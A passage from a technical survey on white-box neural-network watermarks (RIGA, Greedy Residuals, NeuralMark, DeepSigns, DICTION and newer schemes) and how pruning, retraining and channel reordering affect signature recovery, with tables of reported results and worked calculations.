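Wang and Kerschbaum also tried fine-pruning, in which an attacker removes the neurons that respond least to the training data and then retrains the network. They pruned more neurons until accuracy noticeably dropped, then retrained all layers at various learning rates. The extractor needs an input of fixed length, so they presumably zeroed the neurons rather than cutting them out of the marked layer.

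The table gives the network's accuracy once the signature was "moderately removed", meaning more than 15% of the bits were wrong or the signature loss had exceeded 0.1. "Never" means the signature stayed within both limits throughout retraining.

| Initial learning rate | Digits | Faces | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in original training | Never | Never | Never |
| 0.01 | Never | Never | Never |
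| 0.02 | Never | 50.96% | Never |
| 0.03 | 8.92% | 50.00% | Never |
| 0.04 | 10.84% | 51.64% | 22.36% |
| 0.05 | 10.22% | 50.00% | 22.86% |

Every number in the table is close to what guessing would achieve, which is 10% for ten digits, 50% for two genders and 20% for reviews rated from one to five. The signature became unreliable only in networks that had stopped working. The learning rates that damaged it were at least 200 times the original rate of 0.0001. Retraining without pruning gave similar figures, which suggests that the large training steps did the damage and the pruning contributed little.

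This is better evidence for RIGA than survival at 99% sparsity, because it covers an attacker who tries to recover the lost accuracy. Its main gap is that Wang and Kerschbaum do not report what share of neurons they pruned. They stopped when accuracy began to suffer, but a thief who plans to retrain could prune well past that point and recover some of the accuracy afterward.

### Greedy Residuals

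Liu, Weng and Zhu (2021), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals*, keep a simple reading rule but apply it only to a few important weights. They argue that changing only these weights does less harm to the network. They also expect the signature to be more robust, because the selected weights preserve much of what the network has learned.

*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the extraction. The extractor flattens the marked layer's weights into a list and replaces groups of neighbouring weights with their averages (average pooling). It arranges the results in rows and keeps a fixed share of each row, choosing the values that are largest in absolute terms. It then averages these and takes the sign of the average as a bit. Yan and colleagues set the share to one half when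 they reproduced the scheme.

Suppose a row holds the pooled values 0.5, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The extractor keeps 0.5 and −0.3, whose average is 0.1, and reads a 1. Pruning the weights behind −0.1 changes nothing, since the extractor had already discarded that value. But if pruning removes the weights behind 0.5, the extractor keeps −0.3 and 0.2 instead, whose average is −0.05, and reads a 0.

Unlike a fixed key, the extractor in the example selects its values afresh from whatever network it is given, so pruning can change which values it selects as well as the values themselves. When a large value disappears, a smaller one takes its place, and training did less to push that value toward the right sign.

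### NeuralMark's hashed filter

Yao and colleagues' *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* proposes NeuralMark, which also reads only part of a layer but chooses the weights without regard to their size. The owner hashes a random key matrix to produce the signature, a string of bits from which nobody can feasibly recover the matrix. The owner then repeats the signature along the flattened weights of the marked layer and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. The standard setting uses four rounds of this filtering, each applied to the weights kept in the round before.

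About half the bits of a hash are ones, so each round removes about half the remaining weights, and four rounds leave roughly a sixteenth. In a layer of 36,864 weights, like the one in the original pruning experiment, about 2,304 would remain. The extractor pools these into averages, multiplies them by the key matrix and thresholds the results, much as in the older scheme.

The filter is meant to make it unlikely that an owner and a thief write into the same weights, but it does little against ordinary pruning. The selection doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so pruning 80% of the layer will on average delete 80% of the selected weights. More filtering can even weaken the signature, because it leaves fewer weights to average in each group. Six rounds would leave about 576 of the 36,864 weights, and eight would leave about 144. Yao and colleagues found slightly lower resistance to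 pruning with six and eight rounds than with four.

### The pruning comparison

Yao and colleagues compared NeuralMark with the linear key of Uchida and colleagues (which they call VanillaMark), Greedy Residuals (GreedyMark), and VoteMark, which adds random noise to the marked weights and takes a majority vote over several readings. They embedded signatures in two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), and two collections of object photographs, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. They then set a growing, randomly chosen share of the marked layer's weights to zero.

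NeuralMark's detection rate, the share of bits read correctly, stayed near 100% as pruning increased. VanillaMark and VoteMark also resisted pruning strongly, and GreedyMark was the weakest of the four. Yao and colleagues suggest that GreedyMark depends on several important weights, so removing them weakens it. They present most of these results as curves, but a separate test of average pooling gives exact figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The detection rates appear below as wrong bits out of 256. Before pruning, a ResNet-18 marked with NeuralMark had an accuracy of 76.34%.

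| Weights zeroed at random | Accuracy, with pooling | Wrong bits, with pooling | Accuracy, without pooling | Wrong bits, without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69.86% | 0 | 71.82% | 24 |
| 60% | 43.88% | 2 | 57.50% | 55 |
| 80% | 9.85% | 2 | 16.14% | 77 |

With pooling, the signature clearly survives more pruning than the network's accuracy does. At 80% pruning, the network misclassifies nine pictures in ten. In the conference version, Yao and colleagues describe accuracy on CIFAR-10 as degrading "slightly" under pruning. That word would not fit the CIFAR-100 results, where accuracy falls by more than six percentage points at 40% pruning and more than 32 at 60%. They did not retrain the pruned networks in these tests, so a thief with access to the training data might recover some of the lost accuracy by retraining.

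The version without pooling shows that a linear key does not guarantee safety from pruning. The conference version accepts a signature only if at least 88.29% of the bits match, which allows at most 29 errors in 256 bits. Without pooling, the signature passes at 40% pruning but fails at 60%, when the network still classifies more than half the pictures correctly. That accuracy would be too low for most thieves, but retraining could raise it.

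In this comparison, NeuralMark has no clear advantage over the plain linear key against pruning, but it resists overwriting better. In one test, an attacker wrote a new signature with 1,000 times the original weighting. NeuralMark still recovered every bit of the old signature, while VanillaMark recovered only 53.90%, little better than guessing.

### Why pooling helps

The figures without pooling fit a short calculation. Let a_i be the contribution of weight i to a bit's score, so that the score is S = Σ a_i. If an attacker deletes each weight with probability c, the remaining score has

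mean = (1 − c) S

standard deviation = √(c(1 − c) Σ a_i²)

The bit is safe when the mean is large compared with the standard deviation. Their ratio, ignoring the sign of S, is

ρ √((1 − c)/c), where ρ = |S| / √(Σ a_i²)

If N weights contribute equally in the same direction, ρ is √N. In a real layer many contributions cancel, so ρ can be small even when thousands of weights enter the sum. When many weights contribute, the remaining score is roughly normally distributed, and the probability that the bit flips equals the probability that a standard normal value exceeds this ratio.

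If ρ is 1 for every bit, the calculation predicts 28, 53 and 79 wrong bits out of 256 at the three pruning levels, close to the 24, 55 and 77 that Yao and colleagues found without pooling. Each bit therefore survived about as well as if its whole score were the size of one typical random fluctuation, even though many weights contributed to it. With pooling, two bits were wrong at 60% pruning and two at 80%, which correspond to ρ values of about 3 and 5. Two errors are too few to estimate ρ precisely, but it is clearly several times higher than without pooling.

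Pooling raises ρ in the same way that averaging over filters does in the original scheme. Training shifts all the weights in a group in the same direction, so pooling preserves that shift while the weights' unrelated variations partly cancel.

A spread signature's resistance to pruning therefore depends only partly on how many weights each bit uses. The combined contribution of those weights to the bit's score must also be large relative to the random variation that pruning introduces. When it is, pruning more weights lowers the score gradually, and the first errors appear only after many weights have been removed.

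### When a few large weights carry the signature

The damage to a concentrated signature depends much more on which weights the attacker deletes than the damage to a spread-out one does. *WaterMAS* (2024) describes the scheme of Uchida and colleagues as spreading the signature over all of a layer's weights. It also describes a scheme at the other extreme, which stores bits in the signs of the most significant weights. If such a scheme used only the largest tenth of a layer's weights, deleting the smallest weights first would leave the signature untouched up to 90% sparsity and remove half of its weights at 95%. Random pruning would remove half of them at 50% sparsity, and deleting the largest weights first would remove them all at 10%.

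Greedy Residuals is less extreme, since it selects pooled averages rather than single weights, and a large average can include small weights. It still favours values that magnitude pruning should tend to spare. Yao and colleagues used random pruning, which deletes large and small weights alike and so removes this protection. They found that GreedyMark is weak against random pruning, but it may be much more robust to the magnitude pruning that engineers normally use.

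That could also explain an apparent disagreement about the scheme. Yan and colleagues report that the selected weights were more stable than the whole layer in the original paper's ablation tests, which compare versions of a method with parts removed or changed. Yao and colleagues found a whole-layer key more resistant. Both findings can be true if stability depends on the kind of change made to the weights.

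Retraining experiments provide some support for this. Yao and colleagues took networks marked on CIFAR-10 and retrained only the marked layer and the final classifier on CIFAR-100. In AlexNet, 97.65% of GreedyMark's bits were still correct, compared with 74.21% of VanillaMark's. In ResNet-18 the figures were 82.42% and 70.31%, although the GreedyMark network reached only 19.94% accuracy on the new task, against 49.97% for the VanillaMark network. Gradual retraining is less likely to flip the sign of a large value because the value has further to move, but deletion removes it in a single step. All of NeuralMark's bits were correct in both networks, so a signature can resist retraining without being concentrated in large weights.

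Some designs use both large values and averaging. In Liu, Weng and colleagues (2023), *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification*, the owner combines a layer's weights with a secret input, called a passport, to produce settings for a later part of the network. These settings come from the largest resulting values, which the paper says make the watermark more robust. But the scheme reads each bit of the signature from the sign of an average, so no bit depends on a single maximum that pruning could remove. Training pushes these averages at least 0.1 away from zero.

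*LineageMark* (2026) selects weights predicted to remain stable, then reads each bit from a combined score over a group of them. It also splits the signature into chunks and assigns them in rotation to many weight matrices. With four chunks and twenty matrices, for example, each chunk would have five copies. An attacker who zeroed one matrix would destroy one copy of one chunk, and the owner could still recover that chunk from the other four copies.

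## Pruning and signatures carried by activations

A signature in the activations depends on more of the network than a signature in the weights does. Uchida and colleagues read their signature from one layer's weights, so pruning any other layer does not change it. DeepSigns, for example, stores its bits in the average activations for selected classes of input. A layer's activations depend on the input, its own weights and the weights of every earlier layer, so pruning any of those layers can change the bits.

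### Writing bits into class averages

DeepSigns embeds signatures in classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. In a late layer, pictures of the same class tend to produce similar activations. If the layer has M neurons, each picture's activations are a point in M-dimensional space, and the pictures of one class form a cloud. Rouhani and colleagues model each cloud as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and write the signature into its centre.

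The owner picks one or more classes at random, draws N random bits for each, and generates a key A with M rows and N columns of standard normal numbers. Training then adjusts the network and the centres together, with two terms added to the ordinary task loss. One of them is

‖μ_y − f(x)‖² − Σ_{i≠y} ‖μ_i − f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the list of activations for picture x, y is the picture's class and μ_i is the centre of class i. Minimising this term pulls each picture's activations towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres. The other term is the cross-entropy between the signature and sigmoid(μA), where μ is the centre of a chosen class. It works like the signature loss of Uchida and colleagues, with a class centre in place of the averaged weights. Rouhani and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 0.01.

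The signature loss thus moves the centres, and the clustering term makes the activations follow. To read the signature, the owner runs key inputs from the chosen classes through the suspect network and averages the marked layer's activations over each class. The bit score is

s_j = Σ_i A_ij m_i

where m_i is neuron i's average activation for the class. A positive score means 1 and a negative score means 0. Rouhani and colleagues used 1% of the training data as key inputs.

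### How pruning shifts a class average

Pruning errors build up from layer to layer. Let h be the activations that enter a layer, W the layer's weights and D the part of W that pruning deletes. If pruning earlier layers has already changed h by e, the layer's weighted sums change by

(W − D)e − Dh

The term Dh is what the deleted weights used to contribute. The term (W − D)e is the earlier error, passed on through the surviving weights. Every layer up to the marked one adds and passes on error in this way, although errors from different layers can partly cancel. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, never enlarges a change and sometimes removes it. Pruning layers after the marked one has no effect on the signature.

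Averaging over key inputs removes some of this error. Part of the change in a neuron's activation is common to the whole class, and averaging does not reduce it. The rest varies from image to image, and averaging over n key images shrinks it to about 1/√n of its usual size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so using 1% of them as keys gives 500 images, which shrinks the varying part by a factor of about 22 if they all belong to one class.

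In an example layer with two neurons and three inputs, neuron 1 has the weights 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1, and neuron 2 has 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. Magnitude pruning at 67% sparsity keeps only the 0.9 and the 0.7. Two key pictures of the same class, A and B, give the layer the inputs (1, 2, 0.5) and (1, 0, 1.5).

| | Neuron 1 before | Neuron 1 after | Neuron 2 before | Neuron 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.65 | 1.40 |
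| Picture B | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.70 |

Neuron 1's activation falls by 0.35 for picture A and rises by 0.15 for picture B, so its average falls by only 0.10. Neuron 2's activation falls for both pictures, by an average of 0.40. If the key entries for some bit are −0.5 and 0.6, the score falls from 0.16 to −0.03 and the bit flips. If pruning an earlier layer had also reduced picture A's second input from 2 to 1.8, neuron 2's average would be 0.63 and the score −0.07.

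In a real layer, whether a bit flips depends on how its score compares with the overall shift. A shift unrelated to the key typically changes the score by about the shift's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), as with deleted weights under a linear key. A bit is therefore fairly safe when its score is several times that length.

Retraining after pruning restores accuracy, but it does not necessarily restore the class averages that carried the signature. If the marked layer has 512 neurons and the next layer is the output layer for ten classes, the network's answers depend on only ten weighted sums of those 512 activations. Many different sets of activations give the same ten sums, so retraining on the ordinary task does not directly push the averages back to their earlier values.

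*ROSE* (2022), which studies another kind of watermark, reports that randomly pruning the whole network harmed watermark recovery more than pruning only the fully connected layers. However, pruning the whole network at the same rate also removes many more weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors from earlier layers.

### The DeepSigns pruning test

Rouhani and colleagues marked the second-to-last layer of three networks.

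| Network | Task | Signature | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 4 bits | 98.54% | 98.13% |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 78.47% | 80.70% |
| Wide residual | CIFAR-10 | 128 bits | 91.42% | 92.02% |

They set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, then retrained the rest on the ordinary task while keeping the deleted weights at zero. Unlike the original test by Uchida and colleagues, this test includes the retraining a capable thief would do, and it exposes the signature to errors from every earlier layer.

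The signatures survived up to 90% sparsity on the digit task and up to 99% on CIFAR-10. A separate DeepSigns watermark, which the owner reads from the network's answers, survived only up to 60% on the digit task and 35% on CIFAR-10. Rouhani and colleagues found that whenever pruning caused a substantial BER, accuracy had also fallen far below the original network's. On this evidence, pruning and retraining did not give a thief an accurate network without a signature.

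The highest sparsities probably apply only to very short signatures. Elsewhere in the paper, Rouhani and colleagues give 80% as the limit for the wide residual network, so the 99% figure must come from the small convolutional network, which carried only 4 bits. Four bits are easy to protect because training can give each a large score without moving the class centres far. A match also proves little, since an unrelated network would match all four bits about one time in sixteen. The 80% figure is more informative because the wide residual network carried 128 bits, the most that Rouhani and colleagues reported it could hold in a separate capacity test.

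The digit network could hold up to 64 bits in the same test. Pruning it with a 64-bit signature would have shown how much of the 90% tolerance came from using only four bits.

### Comparing activations with weights

Rouhani and colleagues also concluded that DeepSigns resists pruning better than the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, with a limit of 80% for DeepSigns and 65% for the older scheme. These figures come from different experiments, with different layers and signature lengths, and the older scheme's signature had only two wrong bits at 80% pruning.

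A direct comparison from the same research group gave the opposite result. In *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*, Chen, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues (2018) wrote 128 bits into the second-to-last fully connected layer of the wide residual network, once with each scheme, and then set the smallest weights to zero. Both signatures withstood a wide range of pruning, but the one in the weights was slightly more robust. The signature in the weights was also more robust on the group's other two networks.

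This comparison is more reliable because it holds the network, layer and signature length fixed, and its result goes against the group's own scheme. Errors from pruning earlier layers can build up in the activations but don't change the marked layer's weights, which fits the result. Chen and colleagues still rated DeepSigns best overall. When an attacker overwrote the signature with a new one, the weight-based signature had a BER of 31% to 53%, while DeepSigns had no wrong bits.

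How much a slight difference in robustness matters depends on the decision threshold. Chen and colleagues required a BER of zero, so a single wrong bit in 128 counted as a failure. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes against many attacks. They based their thresholds on how many bits match in unmarked networks. For DeepSigns on CIFAR-10, the threshold was about 53% of bits correct, which would tolerate dozens of errors in a 128-bit signature.

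Lukas and colleagues also found that embedding DeepSigns in a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points. The other schemes lowered it by about one point. DeepSigns was the only scheme they could defeat by reordering neurons alone.

### DICTION's trained extractor

Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022), in *DICTION*, argue that DeepSigns becomes fragile when the signature is long. The key pictures are a small part of the training data and resemble the rest. Training for the signature moves their activations in a different direction from the one in which training for accuracy moves the activations of similar pictures. Later retraining can move the key pictures' activations back towards the others and erase the signature.

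DICTION changes both the key inputs and the extractor. Its key inputs are images of random noise, with each pixel drawn from a standard normal distribution. The extractor is a three-layer network trained much like RIGA's, except that it is trained on activations and its only unmarked example is the original network. To read the signature, the owner averages the extractor's outputs over many noise images and thresholds the result. The owner can generate as many images as needed, so there is no fixed limit on how far averaging can reduce errors that vary between inputs.

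Bellafqira and Coatrieux wrote 256-bit signatures into the second-to-last layer of four networks and pruned the smallest weights in each layer. Their method, DICTION, tolerated between 90% and 95% sparsity. Where its bit error rate became substantial, the network had also lost much of its accuracy. Their implementation of DeepSigns was more vulnerable to pruning at the same signature length.

They report exact error rates for retraining without pruning, which help explain the difference. The table shows the bit error rate (BER) of the 256-bit signatures before the attack and after 150 epochs (passes through the training data).

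| Network | DeepSigns before | DeepSigns after | DICTION before | DICTION after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0% | 51.56% | 0% | 0% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 40.26% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 36.32% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet, digits | 12.5% | 54.29% | 0% | 0% |

LeNet's marked layer has only 64 activations, compared with 512 in the other networks, and DeepSigns could not fit all the bits into it even before the attack. Rouhani and colleagues had found no errors after 200 epochs of retraining, but they used signatures of 4 and 128 bits. They also retrained at the learning rate from the end of the original training, while Bellafqira and Coatrieux began at ten times that rate. The two results are therefore compatible, and a long DeepSigns signature may survive pruning but disappear when a thief retrains the network at a high learning rate to recover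 accuracy.

The comparison may somewhat overstate DICTION's advantage. Bellafqira and Coatrieux increased the weight of DeepSigns' extra loss terms until the BER reached zero, which doesn't ensure a large safety margin. They also report no test on unmarked networks pruned to 90% or 95%, so DICTION's extractor, like RIGA's, may tend to output the owner's bits even when a network has no watermark.

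### Newer schemes

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how trained extractors behave when the signature is absent. It studies spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate through discrete pulses over time. Each neuron keeps a running internal value, its membrane potential, and fires when this value reaches a threshold. MeMark stores each bit in one neuron's potential at one moment while the network processes a secret input. The bit is 1 if the potential is at or above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

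Riaño and colleagues compared the firing threshold with a trained extractor that read the same potentials. Both recovered every bit when the network received the secret input. On unrelated inputs, where about 50% of the bits should match the signature, the firing threshold matched 51.6% and the trained extractor 71.5%. A version modelled on DICTION, which reads activations instead of potentials, matched 57.5%. These tests used unrelated inputs rather than pruned networks, but they show that a trained extractor can favour the owner's bits.

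MeMark's signatures survived heavy pruning, but the pruning left the model much worse than guessing at predicting text. Riaño and colleagues marked 20 copies of SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million parameters, each with a different 64-bit key. Pruning 90% of the weights changed none of the key bits in any copy, but it raised the model's loss on unseen text from about 5.05 to 46.2. Giving equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens, for example, would produce a loss of about 10.8.

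Surprisingly, pruning did this much harm without flipping any of the 1,280 bits, even though MeMark does not average over inputs. Only 200 steps of further training on the unpruned copies reduced the number of correct bits per key by an average of 1.1. Most of the pruning damage may have occurred in layers after the neurons that held the signature, but the paper does not report how the pruning was distributed across layers.

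Riaño and colleagues also attacked a smaller spiking network with 90% pruning combined with 250 steps of retraining. Its 32-bit signature had no errors. This is the more relevant attack, but they do not report how well the network worked afterwards.

A signature can also disappear at much lower sparsity. *ActiveMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) marks large image models that other developers adapt for their own tasks. It uses 1,000 pictures, each with its own random 32-bit message. A small encoder network inserts the message into the model's internal representation of the picture, the model's later layers process that representation, and a decoder reads the message from the final output. The signature therefore survives only if pruning leaves the path from encoder to decoder intact. Because each picture has its own message, the owner cannot average the activations for one message over many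 pictures.

A picture counts as a detection if no more than a set number of bits are wrong. Chistyakova and Pautov set this limit at five in their statistical analysis. After they pruned the smallest 20% of the weights in DINOv2, one of the models, the detection rate was still 100%, but pruning 40% lowered it to 49.5%. They expect at least 750 detections in 1,000 from a marked copy and at most 600 from an independent model, so the pruned copy would pass as independent. But the two independent models they tested had no detections, so a rate of 49.5% would still be strong evidence of copying, and a lower threshold could have caught this copy. They did not retrain the pruned model or report its accuracy, so it is unclear whether a thief would want to use it.

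Some networks have learned activation functions, which give the owner another place to put a watermark. *Watermarking Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Emerging Networked Applications via Activation Perturbation* (2025) uses these functions to watermark classifiers of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The watermark survived 60% pruning, both with and without retraining, while many of the schemes it was compared with did not. The test stopped at 60% because the networks' accuracy had fallen considerably by then.

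## Channel and filter pruning

Removing whole channels, unlike zeroing weights, makes the tensors smaller. This deletes some of the values that carried the signature, and the owner may no longer know which column of the key corresponds to each remaining value.

### Ranking and removing channels

Engineers often rank channels by the sum of the absolute weights in each filter, known as its L1 norm:

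‖F_k‖₁ = Σ |F_k,a,b,c|

Here k is the number of the filter, and the sum runs over its input channels and grid positions.

Another common ranking uses batch normalisation, a step that often follows a convolutional layer. It first rescales each channel to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over a batch of inputs, which gives ẑ, and then computes

z_out = γẑ + β

where γ and β are learned separately for each channel. A method called network slimming removes the channels with the smallest scale γ.

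The two rankings can disagree. Normalisation cancels the scale of a filter, so multiplying all its weights by ten barely changes the network's output but makes the L1 norm ten times larger. The scale γ avoids this problem, but it separates useful channels from useless ones best when training has pushed the useless ones towards zero. Network slimming originally included a training penalty to do this. Zhao and colleagues left the penalty out because they wanted to prune finished networks, and the L1 ranking did better in their tests. The accuracies below are for networks that lost either 17.5% or 52.5% of the channels in each convolutional layer, about 35% on average, and were then retrained for 20 or 40 epochs.

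| Network and task | Unpruned | Pruned by γ | Pruned by L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 92.04% | 92.19% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 94.92% | 93.25% | 94.02% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 93.90% | 92.47% | 93.96% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 70.00% | 68.73% | 68.97% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 76.80% | 72.63% | 74.77% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 74.59% | 68.59% | 72.05% |

With the better ranking, a thief who has training data can therefore remove about a third of the channels and lose less than three percentage points of accuracy. Yan and colleagues argue that pruning can fully remove a white-box signature only by deleting so many weights that the network is no longer useful. Their argument is about pruning that sets weights to zero, and it does not apply to pruning that changes a layer's shape.

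Removing a filter also means removing its γ and β and the next layer's weights for its output. This is harder in residual networks, which add the outputs of different layers channel by channel, so those outputs must keep the same number of channels in the same order. To handle this, Zhao and colleagues inserted selection layers that mask out unwanted channels after such an addition. How easily a thief can remove a marked layer's input channels therefore depends on where the layer sits in the network.

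### One marked layer, pruned in two places

The layer that Uchida and colleagues marked is a 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 tensor, and the key for its 256-bit signature has 256 rows and 576 columns. Pruning can shrink either of the tensor's two dimensions of size 64.

| Removed | Tensor | Averages | Does the key fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 | 576 | Yes |
| 16 of the layer's own filters | 3 × 3 × 64 × 48 | 576 | Yes |
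| 16 of its input channels | 3 × 3 × 48 × 64 | 432 | No |

If the thief removes 16 of the layer's own filters, each average covers 48 weights instead of 64, but there are still 576 averages. The new score is

s'_j = (64/48)(s_j − R_j)

where R_j is the removed filters' contribution to the old score. The factor 64/48 is positive, so the changed divisor cannot alter a sign. Only R_j can, and it is very unlikely to. The signature loss pushes all 64 filters in the same direction, so each filter on its own tends to give a score of the right sign, and the bit score is the average of these 64 filter scores. If the filter scores have a standard deviation of τ, removing 16 filters at random typically moves their average by about 0.07τ. For a typical shift to reach the estimated score of 7.6, τ would have to exceed 100, and the layer's weights would need a standard deviation above 4.

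The divisor matters when the threshold is not zero. In DeepMarks, scores for a 1 lie near 1 and the threshold is 0.85. If an attacker zeroes 16 of 64 filters but leaves them in place, the average still divides by 64, so the scores fall to about 0.75 and the 1s are read as 0s. If the attacker deletes the filters, the average divides by 48 and the scores stay near 1, so deleting filters harms the signature less than zeroing them.

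Removing 16 filters from the preceding layer instead takes 16 input channels from the marked layer. Each channel has nine averages, so the marked layer loses 144 averages and the key's dimensions no longer match the number that remain.

### Reading with and without index alignment

An owner who knows which channels were pruned can restore the list to 576 entries by filling the 144 gaps with zeros. Deleting the corresponding 144 columns from the key gives the same result. If the missing channels carried an average share of the signature, each score falls by a quarter, from 7.6 to 5.7.

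The loss varies more from bit to bit than when an attacker deletes scattered weights. Scattered pruning usually leaves some of the 64 weights in each average, but removing an input channel deletes all 64 at nine positions.

The calculation for NeuralMark also works here, with c as the share of averages that the attacker removes. The chance that a bit flips again depends on ρ√((1 − c)/c), where ρ is the size of the bit's score relative to random fluctuations. With a random key, ρ depends on how crowded the signature is. If training writes b bits with equal scores into n averages, and makes the averages no larger than it must, then

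ρ ≈ √((n − b)/b)

For 256 bits in 576 averages, ρ is about 1.1. For 64 bits it is about 2.8.

| Input channels removed | Expected wrong bits out of 256 | Expected wrong bits out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 64 | Fewer than 1 | 0 |
| 16 of 64 | 7 | 0 |
| 32 of 64 | 34 | Fewer than 1 |
| 48 of 64 | 66 | 3 |

These are estimates rather than measurements, and they are optimistic for the owner because the variation required for the network's own task lowers ρ further. They suggest that a long signature that survives 65% magnitude pruning without error could lose dozens of bits when half the input channels are removed, even if the owner knows which ones.

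An owner who does not know which channels are missing makes many more errors in reading the signature. Suppose the averages are listed channel by channel, the thief has removed every fourth channel, and the owner uses the first 432 columns of the key. Only the first three channels, with 27 averages, still line up. The expected BER is about 48%, although three quarters of the averages that carry the signature are still in the layer. Removing the first channel alone would shift all the others out of place and push the BER to about 50%.

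Trying every possible alignment is not a good solution. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 channels out of 64. An owner who could test them all and keep the best match to the signature might find around 190 of 256 bits matching in an unrelated network by chance. The owner therefore needs to work out the alignment from the weights or activations, without using the signature as a guide.

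### Activations and normalisation scales

For signatures in activations, the effects of the two cuts are reversed. *A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) describes the same reversal for attacks that only reorder channels. Reordering a layer's output channels does not affect the signature of Uchida and colleagues but breaks that of DeepSigns, while reordering its input channels does the opposite.

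If a DeepSigns layer has 512 neurons and pruning removes 128 of them, each class average shrinks to 384 entries and no longer fits the 512-row key. An owner who knows which neurons were removed can fill the gaps with zeros, as before. If pruning removes input channels instead, the class average keeps its 512 entries in order, but their values shift, as they do after magnitude pruning. Both kinds of pruning therefore damage an activation signature, whereas the averaged-weight signature is almost unaffected when its own layer loses filters.

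Some signatures tie each bit to a single channel. In their work on structural obfuscation, Yan and colleagues describe IPR-GAN, a scheme for image generators that stores each bit in the sign of one channel's γ. Removing 16 of 64 channels deletes 16 bits. Even an owner who knows which channels are missing can only guess those bits, and should expect to get eight wrong. Network slimming ranks channels by the magnitude of γ, the same parameter whose sign holds the signature. Keeping every γ well away from zero would not help against a thief who removes a fixed percentage of channels, since some channels will always have the smallest values.

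A few extractors accept a layer of any size. Greedy Residuals still produces a string of the right length when channels are added or removed, but the string may be wrong. When Yan and colleagues added channels to a network watermarked with Greedy Residuals, the extractor ran normally but its output had a bit error rate of 57.57%. NeuralMark has a similar weakness because it repeats its filter along the flattened weights, so a deletion shifts every later weight relative to the filter.

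### Recovering the order of channels

Published bit error rates are hard to find for marked layers that have physically lost input channels. Most pruning tests set weights to zero without changing the layer's shape, as RIGA's fine-pruning test presumably did. The best evidence on lost alignment comes from attacks that reorder, rescale or add channels without changing the network's outputs. Channel pruning removes values and disrupts alignment at the same time, while these attacks show the effect of lost alignment separately.

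*And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that made the signatures of nine white-box schemes almost random without affecting accuracy. The attack shuffles the neurons within a layer and rearranges the next layer to match. It also multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. The two changes cancel out because ReLU's output scales in proportion to its input. Finally, the attack flips the signs of some weights and compensates in neighbouring layers. It needs no training data or knowledge of the scheme.

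Reordering alone can be enough. De Sousa Trias and colleagues reordered every layer of several marked networks and obtained the following error rates, again without changing the networks' performance.

| Network | Task | BER, Uchida and colleagues | BER, DeepSigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Image classification | 51% | 37.5% |
| ResNet34 | Image classification | 45% | 31.25% |
| DeepLabV3 | Dividing images into regions | 31.25% | – |
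| DVC | Video compression | 62.5% | – |

They then recovered the order of the neurons by comparing each neuron's weights with those in the original marked model, using cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists of weights are proportional. The method also worked when they combined reordering with magnitude pruning, noise, retraining or rounding of the weights.

The same comparison should reveal which channels a thief has deleted, since 48 surviving filters would each match one of the 64 originals and leave 16 unmatched. The owner would have to start at the first layer, because its input channels are the red, green and blue parts of the picture, which pruning leaves alone. Once the owner knows which filters remain there, they can line up and compare the weights in the second layer, then do the same for each later layer. Ordinary pruning makes this easier because it keeps the surviving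 filters in their original order. Heavy retraining would make it harder by changing the weights.

Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, identify neurons by their responses instead. They generate 160 special inputs (triggers), each of which makes every neuron in the marked layer respond at a level near either 0 or 2.5. A neuron's pattern of low and high responses to the triggers is its code. For a layer of 128 neurons, the codes can tolerate up to 64 wrong positions out of 160. To prepare for later changes to the network, they also optimise the triggers on six altered copies of the marked model, three retrained and three with neurons pruned.

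They tested the method on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with four signature schemes, including Greedy Residuals and the scheme of Uchida and colleagues. The table shows how often verification succeeded on ResNet-18 with the more robust triggers, averaged over three datasets. Verification never succeeded without alignment.

| Scheme | Reordered | Retrained and reordered | Pruned and reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
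| Uchida and colleagues | 95.5% | 90.3% | 74.3% |
| Passports | 95.1% | 75.2% | 76.5% |
| Greedy Residuals | 98.0% | 87.4% | 82.6% |
| MTLSign | 98.6% | 87.9% | 83.9% |

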